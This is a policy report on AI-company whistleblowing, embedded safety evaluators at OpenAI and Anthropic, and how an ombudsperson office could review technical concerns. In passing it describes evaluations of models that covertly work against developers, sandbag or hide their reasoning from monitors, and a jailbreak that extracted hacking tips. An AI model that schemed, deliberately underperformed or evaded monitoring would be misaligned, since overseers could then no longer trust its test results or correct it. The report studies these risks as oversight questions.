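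The break-in strengthened the case for giving outside testers earlier access to models, which they had usually received shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees and hoped to do this work itself.

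In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Under his pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. On 12 September Sam Altman called the access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would provide it too.

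Ten days later OpenAI published its own priorities for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, one of which is that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic also signed it. One of the accord's four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce them in court. Koch and his co-authors say OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

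### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust their work required. The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

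Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues say in the letter that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

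Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve "monitorability", meaning the ability to catch a model's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning. He says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

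Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her own inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

The three also deny leaking to The Information, which reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model had raised security concerns. They say the article undermined their own work on monitorability. They heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

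The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI says, or still taking shape, as the researchers say. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule on confidentiality and still leave staff unsure what they may tell an investigator it has invited in. Wang accepts that she opened the email, so if her account is complete, her case depends on whether a promptly reported accident justified dismissal, not on how clear the rules were.

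OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing more confidential information or the private affairs of former staff. Without that evidence, outsiders must choose between a general accusation and three detailed denials from people with an obvious interest in the outcome. The timing fits both accounts. OpenAI had just promised evaluators more access and might have wanted to punish staff who were already close to them, but it might equally have been investigating a real leak that September.

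In their letter, none of the three says they lost their job for filing a formal safety concern. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns would therefore have been little help, because Korbak and Balesni needed to know what they could tell an outsider. The law may not help them much either. SB 53 protects certain reports made inside a company or to government authorities. METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a government authority, so Korbak's conversations with it were probably not protected disclosures.

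### What the researchers asked for

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access.

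2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its models. As long as safety depends on it, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

Granting the request for clear rules would be useful whichever account is right. Colleagues of the three need to know which rule was broken, if one was, and need protection from the same treatment if none was. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. She may have misread OpenAI's motives, but an employee who can't tell why three people lost their jobs will probably avoid anything close to what they did.

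Their worst fear about METR did not come true, since OpenAI included METR in the programme it announced in November. Their fear about restricted access was more accurate.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and to share their conclusions with a public that can't see the evidence. It says they should have no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

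METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a particular fact falls into one of them.

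METR's first results, published on 5 November, show how much those redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

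Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An outside expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access.

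METR did publicly disagree with its host, however. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a disagreement threatened a launch or its own access.

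By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Government funding or a legal right of access would partly answer Gyges's objection, because a company could not then end an evaluation just by withdrawing consent.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR already had experience of evaluating frontier models. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside them. The protocols for all four cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and time for responsible disclosure before publication. Each organisation has its own task:

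| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a second assessment of monitoring planned | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
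| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | A public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded in the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research can accept redactions and still explain how they affect its conclusions. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

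Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Those staff can ask for more access, and Transluce will report publicly what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models, even results that show a serious problem.

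The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions directly to the committee. When AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, it found no such direct route for employees. The arrangement with Transluce shows that OpenAI can give someone outside the chain of command a way to reach its directors, and it could offer the same to an ombudsperson.

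Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, but he took its reported refusal to sell to OpenAI for more than $5 billion as a good sign about its motives.

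Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so the programme may well expand.

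### Whether staff can talk to evaluators in confidence

Most OpenAI employees can't count on confidentiality if they take a concern to an embedded evaluator. According to NPR, if someone who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a test result would therefore risk revealing her identity to OpenAI before she had explained the problem. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help someone who needs to keep the contact private.

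An employee on the list can talk to Apollo more easily, but the published conditions don't promise to keep her name from OpenAI. Apollo can publish what she tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but asking OpenAI to confirm a detail that only three people know could reveal who supplied it.

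Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. If nobody was free to mention a more worrying test, an assessor could read thousands of transcripts and never learn that it existed.

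Transluce's published terms don't specify whether employees may bring it concerns. At Anthropic, METR's broader access should bring its staff into contact with more employees, but EconoTimes' account mentions no promise of confidentiality to people who approach them. Amodei's pledge doesn't list hearing employees' concerns as one of the evaluators' tasks. An Anthropic employee should therefore ask METR what it would have to tell the company before sharing any details.

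Even with better terms, evaluators would make poor ombudspersons. Their visits may last only weeks, their agreements limit what they examine, and they need the company's goodwill to return. An evaluator who helped an employee challenge a dismissal could put a whole assessment at risk. A more practical arrangement would let any employee contact evaluators without notifying the company, and let the evaluators use what they learn to decide what to examine. They could refer anyone who needed advice or protection to a separate office.

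### What an ombudsperson could have done

OpenAI does not appear to have had an ombudsperson in October 2026, so the comparison below is reasoning about a disputed case, not evidence that such an office works.

Before the dismissals, an ombudsperson's office inside OpenAI would have been the most useful. While the Hugging Face investigation was under way, Korbak needed quick answers about what he could tell METR. An ombudsperson could not have authorised a disclosure, but could have found the executive with that authority and pressed for a written answer. If several people had asked similar questions, the ombudsperson could have warned the directors, without giving names, that staff didn't understand the rules. Wang would have gained less, because her requests to IT would have been better evidence than an off-the-record conversation.

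Balesni worked across companies, so an industry-wide office might have helped him more. It could have hosted the discussions about monitorability under a contract that set out what each company's staff could share. A government safety institute could also have hosted the discussions, which might have reassured companies that were nervous about cooperating with competitors. Either way, OpenAI would have had to let its staff share confidential details.

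OpenAI had good reason to act quickly once it suspected a breach, because somebody had talked to The Information and a leaker can do more damage each day they keep their access. But the company could have suspended the researchers' access immediately and decided about their jobs later, much as Hanford employers agree to let the council delay a dismissal.

An industry-wide office with a similar agreement could have taken, say, ten working days to read the policies that applied at the time, put every allegation to the researcher concerned, ask METR what Korbak had sent, and ask the executive when Wang reported the email. These are fairly simple questions of fact, and most don't require judging whether any model is dangerous. The office would have needed secure access to the disputed messages, but it would not have needed to publish them.

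An ombudsperson employed by OpenAI could have asked for the same steps, but only from executives who had already lost trust in the researchers, and one of those executives may have owned the inbox in question. A government agency with the legal power could have demanded documents without the company's consent, but it would probably have moved too slowly to prevent the dismissals. Even the proposed federal whistleblower law would give the Department of Labor 180 days. The agency might also have decided that talking to METR wasn't a protected disclosure.

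An independent review might have supported OpenAI. If it had found that Korbak sent METR material that the policies plainly prohibited, or that Balesni's managers had told him to stop, the company would have had a much better answer to the charge that it was punishing people for their safety work. Employees would also have known why their three colleagues were dismissed.

After the dismissals, the most urgent task was finding out whether the remaining staff had become afraid to speak. A company ombudsperson could have heard their worries in private and reported the pattern to the directors, but some staff would have avoided any office that OpenAI paid for. An industry-wide office could have published a short finding on whether the rules were clear and whether each researcher had a chance to respond. Of the possible hosts, only a regulator with inspection powers could have interviewed staff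 without OpenAI's agreement, as the NRC did at Saint Lucie. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI.

OpenAI can answer the researchers' request for clear rules without waiting for any of these offices. It could explain in a few pages what staff may share with each outside organisation, who can approve an exception, and how soon that person must reply. It could also promise not to dismiss anyone for a disclosure that the named person had approved in writing.

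## The technical expertise needed to judge a concern

An investigator with the messages and the policies could have checked most of the facts in the OpenAI dispute without knowing much about AI. Other concerns are much harder for outsiders to judge. LawAI argues that often only the people who helped create a model will be able to identify its risks. That is true of some concerns, but an office that sent every concern to experts would waste their scarce time on questions an investigator could answer.

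### What each concern requires

| Concern | Main question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped or weakened test for dangerous capabilities | Could the model be more dangerous than the result suggests? | A machine-learning researcher, with a biologist, chemist or cybersecurity specialist |
| A model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor | Does the written reasoning still reveal what the model is doing? | A machine-learning researcher |
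| Poor security for model weights | Could someone steal the model? | A computer security specialist |
| A misleading public claim | Does the claim match the company's records? | An investigator, with technical help if the claim is about test results |
| Pressure on a safety team | Did managers push staff to rush or change their work? | An investigator with experience of interviewing |

Concerns about pressure on a safety team take the least technical knowledge to judge. An investigator can compare drafts of a safety report, find out who asked for a paragraph to be removed, and interview the people who wrote it, all without having to decide whether the model is dangerous.

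A misleading claim should be almost as simple to judge, since the investigator only has to compare what the company said with what it did. But many promises are too vague for that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. Some companies had also weakened their rules without publishing a record of the changes, so an investigator would need the version in force on the day of the decision.

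Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. To judge a concern about the security of the weights, a specialist would check who can copy them, whether the system logs each attempt, and whether anyone reads the logs. Banks and defence contractors employ people with these skills, so an ombudsperson's office could probably find a reviewer who has never worked for an AI company.

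An ombudsperson would have trouble finding someone independent to judge an employee's concern that a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. A researcher could give the old and new versions the same tasks, add a hint to some of them, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. If the new version leaves it out more often, the employee is right that something has changed. Researchers may still disagree about how much the change matters, and many of those qualified to judge work for AI companies or used to.

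Complaints often combine several of these questions. If an employee says that managers cut a month of testing to a week, an investigator can confirm the cut from calendars and emails, but only a technical reviewer can judge whether the missing weeks mattered. Whoever takes the first call should separate the factual question from the technical one, so that the investigator can start while the office looks for the right expert.

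### Working through a weakened biology test

Imagine that a researcher thinks her company weakened a test of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company treats a model as dangerous if it correctly answers 60% of 200 expert questions. This one got 70 right, or 35%, and the launch is two weeks away. She says the testers left the model's safeguards on and ran the test only once. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

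The reviewer would need the test plan, the settings, the model's full answers, the scoring, and the messages in which staff chose the method. A useful list of questions comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they developed with advice from 23 experts. They wrote it to improve companies' public reports, but a reviewer could put much the same questions to a company in private:

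1. Did the company test the exact version it plans to release?

2. Which safeguards were active?

3. How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance, for example with better prompts or extra tools? Researchers call this elicitation.

4. How many times did they run the test, and how much did the scores vary?

5. What score would have ruled the danger in or out, and did the company decide this beforehand?

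6. How long did staff have to interpret the results, and did anyone disagree?

A machine-learning researcher could answer the questions about versions, safeguards, elicitation and repeat runs. A biologist would have to judge whether the 200 questions cover the steps that are hard enough to stop people from making a weapon, and whether 60% is a sensible limit. An investigator could find out who disagreed and what happened to their objections.

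The safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer, and users can sometimes get round the refusal. The Star reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Suppose the model refused 60 of the 200 questions and the company counted each refusal as a wrong answer. If the model knew all 60 answers, it could have scored 130, or 65%, which is over the limit, so the company's result can't rule out the danger. If the model had refused only 20 questions, its highest possible score would have been 90, or 45%, and the safeguards would not have changed the conclusion. The reviewer could work this out from the transcripts in an afternoon, without running the model again.

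With 60 refusals, the company needs to repeat the test. It should use the release version with the safeguards off, make a serious effort at elicitation, run the test several times and keep the same limit. Scores of around 40% would settle the concern in the company's favour, provided the biologist thought the questions were good. Scores above 60% would show the researcher was right, and the company's own rules would apply.

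If the model scored 57%, a slightly better prompt might push it over the limit, so two competent biologists could reasonably disagree about whether to release it. The reviewer should then give the directors both opinions and the reasons for each, because choosing between them means deciding how much risk to accept.

### An illustration of screening

Few offices could examine every concern this closely, so someone has to decide which ones deserve it. In an invented example, five of 100 concerns are grave, and a good but imperfect reviewer catches 80% of the grave ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

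| | Grave | Not grave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | About 10 | About 14 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 85 | About 86 |
| All concerns | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Fewer than a third of the 14 flagged concerns are grave, even though the reviewer judges most concerns correctly. Minor concerns are so much more common that the ones flagged by mistake outnumber the grave ones. An office that took all 14 straight to a company's directors would soon lose their attention, so the office needs a second, deeper review first.

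The second reviewer must have better evidence than the first. If the office gave the same summaries to another person with the same error rates, it would end up with about four flagged concerns, roughly three of them grave. The two reviews together would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss about two of the five grave concerns. A second reviewer who can read transcripts and request a new test should miss fewer grave concerns and let through fewer false alarms.

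If the first reviewer fails to recognize a serious concern, it won't get the deeper review that flagged concerns receive. To catch these mistakes, the office could have a specialist reread a sample of the concerns it turned down, and let employees ask for a second review if they learn more.

At the same rates, an office that heard a dozen concerns a year would send only one or two to a deeper review and would receive a grave one about every 20 months. The office would have too little work for a full-time biologist, though it might need to consult one within a day.

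### Who has the experts now

In its 2025 survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked how they made sure that the people handling whistleblowers' reports had enough technical expertise. It offered four main options: AI experts within the team, confidential access to experts elsewhere in the company, standing agreements with independent consultants, and a budget to hire outside experts without management's approval. OpenAI chose only access to internal experts. Google DeepMind chose everything except the standing agreements. The other three companies didn't answer.

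OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with its claim, elsewhere in the survey, that these staff can bring in outside expertise without approval. The staff may have the authority but no budget for it, or OpenAI may have meant lawyers when it referred to outside expertise. It gave the same two answers in 2026.

Two other companies answered the question on expertise in 2026, and both reported access to internal experts. One said it also had AI experts within the team, but it isn't clear which, because the Future of Life Institute's table includes an answer about Meta's policy in Anthropic's column. No company reported a standing agreement with outside consultants in either year.

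The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) separately scored whether companies' investigators were independent and had enough AI expertise and resources. OpenAI and Google got 5 out of 10, and the other six companies got 0. Anthropic's score of 10 in 2026 may reflect its newly published policy more than any new hiring.

Internal experts know the systems best, but they may have helped make the decision they are asked to review. In the biology example, the company's most qualified reviewer could easily be the person who designed the test, and removing the employee's name would not solve that problem.

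Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute has the widest range of specialists. In October 2026 it was recruiting for separate teams on cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, alignment, human influence, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It says it receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million, nearly nine times what its American counterpart was due to receive in 2026. The EU AI Office has only three people reading reports, so they would need colleagues' help with most technical concerns.

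Private evaluators tend to specialise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities, Irregular had tested its hacking, and Apollo Research had looked for scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). METR had early access but chose not to evaluate the model directly, citing limited capacity and a broader project already under way with OpenAI. So an ombudsperson can't assume that METR will have someone free at a few days' notice.

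Third Opinion recruits specialists for each question instead of keeping them on staff, but these specialists can't examine confidential test results. Aviation's reporting system has its own expert analysts, but it also receives enough reports to keep them busy.

### Pay gaps and movement between companies and overseers

Public bodies can't match what AI companies pay. Staff at the UK institute, other than its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star. That is about a third of the self-reported $557,000 median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers, and less than those engineers earn before equity.

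The institute has still managed to recruit. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to spend a few years in government, which some of them call a "tour of duty". Interesting work and early access to models probably help attract them. An ombudsperson's office would have less to offer a researcher, who might spend months on other people's disputes and be unable to publish anything about them.

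Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and in September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion to vice-chair. The chief scientist and research director named by the AI Security Institute had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. An employee who asked the institute to keep former OpenAI staff off her case could rule out some of its most senior people.

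People also move from public roles to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the UK prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

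Recusal works especially badly in an industry with so few companies. A reviewer who owns Anthropic shares shouldn't judge a complaint about Anthropic, nor should she judge one about OpenAI, since delaying a rival's launch could make her richer. She would have to step aside from every case about a leading company, so the office would do better to require its reviewers to hold no shares in any of these companies.

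That rule would be expensive for some experts. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after joining the UK institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by spring 2026. Few people would give up such a gain for a part-time role on a panel, so an office with strict rules would have to rely more on academics and on people who left the industry early.

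### Panels, secondments and outside experts

A standing panel is probably the best way for a small office to keep technical experts available. The office would choose biologists, security specialists and machine-learning researchers in advance, check them for conflicts of interest and have them sign confidentiality terms. If a concern arrived two weeks before a launch, the office could start the review the same day.

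The obvious candidates for a panel are the private evaluators, but the AI companies are their customers. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2026. SecureBio and Irregular worked with both OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI said it had no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government institutes, but it did not say the same of Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and says the payments never depend on their conclusions. An evaluator might still reasonably worry about losing its next contract if it told an ombudsperson that a customer's test was worthless.

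A panel should include several people in each field so that the office can avoid using anyone with ties to the company. The office should also publish panel members' interests. For monitorability, where nearly everyone may have a connection to the industry, the office could ask two researchers with ties to different companies to write separate opinions before discussing the concern. If they agree despite their different interests, the directors have more reason to believe them.

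Experts on secondment, who would join the office for several months and then return to their employers, would bring more recent knowledge. Someone who tested models last month knows which shortcuts are normal and which are alarming. But a secondee from an AI company would be judging either their own employer or a competitor, and would go back knowing other companies' weaknesses. Universities and safety institutes would be safer sources, although an institute that depends on companies for access to models has a reason to avoid offending them.

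A small budget for outside experts would cover the gaps. Suppose each of the 14 flagged concerns in the illustration took two days of an expert's time. At the median pay of an Anthropic engineer, a day's work costs about $2,400, so all 14 reviews would cost just under $70,000. Consultants may charge twice that, and new tests would add computing costs, but the total would still be far less than the cost of hiring a permanent specialist in every field. The pay gap is therefore a bigger problem for an institute that needs a hundred full-time staff than for an office that needs a few weeks of help a year.

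The office would have to control this money. If managers had to approve each expert, they could reject those critical of the company, or delay the decision until the model had been released. The company should be able to object to a particular person on security grounds, in writing and within a day, but the office should choose the replacement.

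## Handling trade secrets and hazardous information

Technical reviewers need lawful access to the evidence before they can judge a disputed test. In the weakened biology test, that evidence includes the company's testing methods, 200 expert questions and a model's answers about making a weapon. An ombudsperson's office needs separate rules for trade secrets and hazardous information, because a leak of the methods would cost the company money, while a leak of the answers could help someone kill people.

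### Four kinds of sensitive material

| Material | Who may lawfully receive it in the United States | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as an unpublished training method | Anyone the company authorises, plus officials and lawyers in some cases | Rivals copy the work and the company loses money |
| Details that would help someone steal or copy a model, such as its weights or the passwords that protect them | Usually the same people, because most of these details are also trade secrets | A thief runs the model without its safeguards, and nobody can get the copy back |
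| Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Often no specific rule, unless the material also falls into another row | Attacks on the public |
| Classified or export-controlled information | For classified material, people with a security clearance and a need to know. For export-controlled material, generally US citizens and permanent residents, while others may need a licence | A foreign state gains a military or intelligence advantage |

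LawAI defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure by AI staff, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them.

A company can agree to let an ombudsperson's office see its trade secrets because the company bears most of the loss if they leak. If information about biological weapons leaks, the public bears the risk of an attack, and the company can't accept that risk for them. An office can reasonably keep trade secrets under an ordinary confidentiality contract, but it should avoid keeping any information about how to make weapons.

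Export rules can suddenly change who may access a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

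The department's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the order treated remote use of a model as an export, although under official guidance from 2009, remote access to software was not one. But an office in the middle of a case would have had to comply before disputing the order. If its only biologist had been British, she could have lost access to the model for more than two weeks. A panel therefore needs at least one US citizen or permanent resident in each field.

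### What US trade-secret law allows

In 2016 Congress gave legal immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in order to report wrongdoing. The provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), is in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. It removes criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if a disclosure meets two conditions:

1. The person confides the secret to an attorney or a public official. The official can work for any level of US government and may receive the information "directly or indirectly".

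2. The person makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. The person disclosing the secret only has to suspect a violation. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can still sue someone who discloses a secret, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the federal act.

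The first gap is that a private ombudsperson is not an official and usually not an attorney. An employee might argue that she was reaching an official "indirectly" through the office, but the argument would be weak if she only wanted advice and had not decided whether to report anything. She would be unlikely to go to prison, because the ordinary offence of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, but she would be more likely to be sued or fired.

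The company can close this gap by authorising the disclosure. It can easily do so for an internal ombudsperson, and an industry-wide office could get the same permission in its contracts with members. Without permission, the office could have an attorney hear the secret first, but the attorney could not safely pass it to a biologist, who is not on the statute's list either.

The second gap concerns lawful dangers. Suppose the company left the model's safeguards on during the biology test by mistake, and no law required it to repeat the test. The researcher might have no violation to suspect, so the immunity would not cover her even if she went to a government official.

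California has narrowed this gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a large developer now breaks state law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer promised in its framework to test with the safeguards off, the researcher can report a suspected violation, and the federal immunity should apply. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, she again has no clear violation to report, and the immunity may not cover her.

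The California Legislature's *SB 53* also forbids companies to stop certain employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, even one that breaks no law. But a state can't widen a federal immunity, so it is unclear whether the company could still bring a federal trade-secret claim.

The immunity also doesn't cover claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement or excuse someone who opens a file without permission. Its text doesn't mention foreign officials. Disclosing a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, is a separate offence, economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring that charge over a safety warning to the UK's AI Security Institute, but an American employee should see a lawyer before sending one.

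Congress could close both gaps with a short amendment that protects confidential reports of serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law, and lets approved ombuds offices receive them. Companies would reasonably want an approved office to prove that it can keep secrets before it receives any reports.

### Showing reviewers only what they need

An employee can usually start by describing her concern in general terms, as people who use Third Opinion do. The office needs evidence only if she is still worried after getting a general answer, and even then it rarely needs the most dangerous parts of that evidence.

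In the biology example, the company could send the office a spreadsheet with one row for each of the 200 questions, marked correct, wrong or refused. The totals would be 70 correct, 70 wrong and 60 refused. The reviewer could see from these totals alone that the result can't rule out the danger, without anyone outside the company reading any of the questions.

The company could cheat by marking 30 of the refusals as wrong answers. The highest possible score would then appear to be 100, below the company's limit of 120. To catch this, the reviewer could check 20 randomly chosen rows against the full transcripts at the company's office. She would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 30 false rows.

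An office could set four levels of access:

1. The adviser who takes the first call hears a general description and sees no documents.

2. An investigator sees messages, test plans and results, after the company has removed any hazardous passages.

3. A technical reviewer reads those passages on the company's premises and takes notes but no copies.

4. A reviewer with a security clearance reads classified material in a government facility.

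Reading on the premises prevents most leaks, but it lets the company control access. The company could delay a review by saying that no room was free until after the launch. The office's agreement should therefore guarantee access within one working day and let the reviewer choose documents from a complete index. The company could check her notes before she leaves, but should be able to remove only categories of information agreed in advance, as Anthropic does with METR's reports.

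A reviewer never needs a copy of the model's weights. She can judge a concern about theft from access lists and logs, and if she has to query the model herself, she can do it on the company's computers.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

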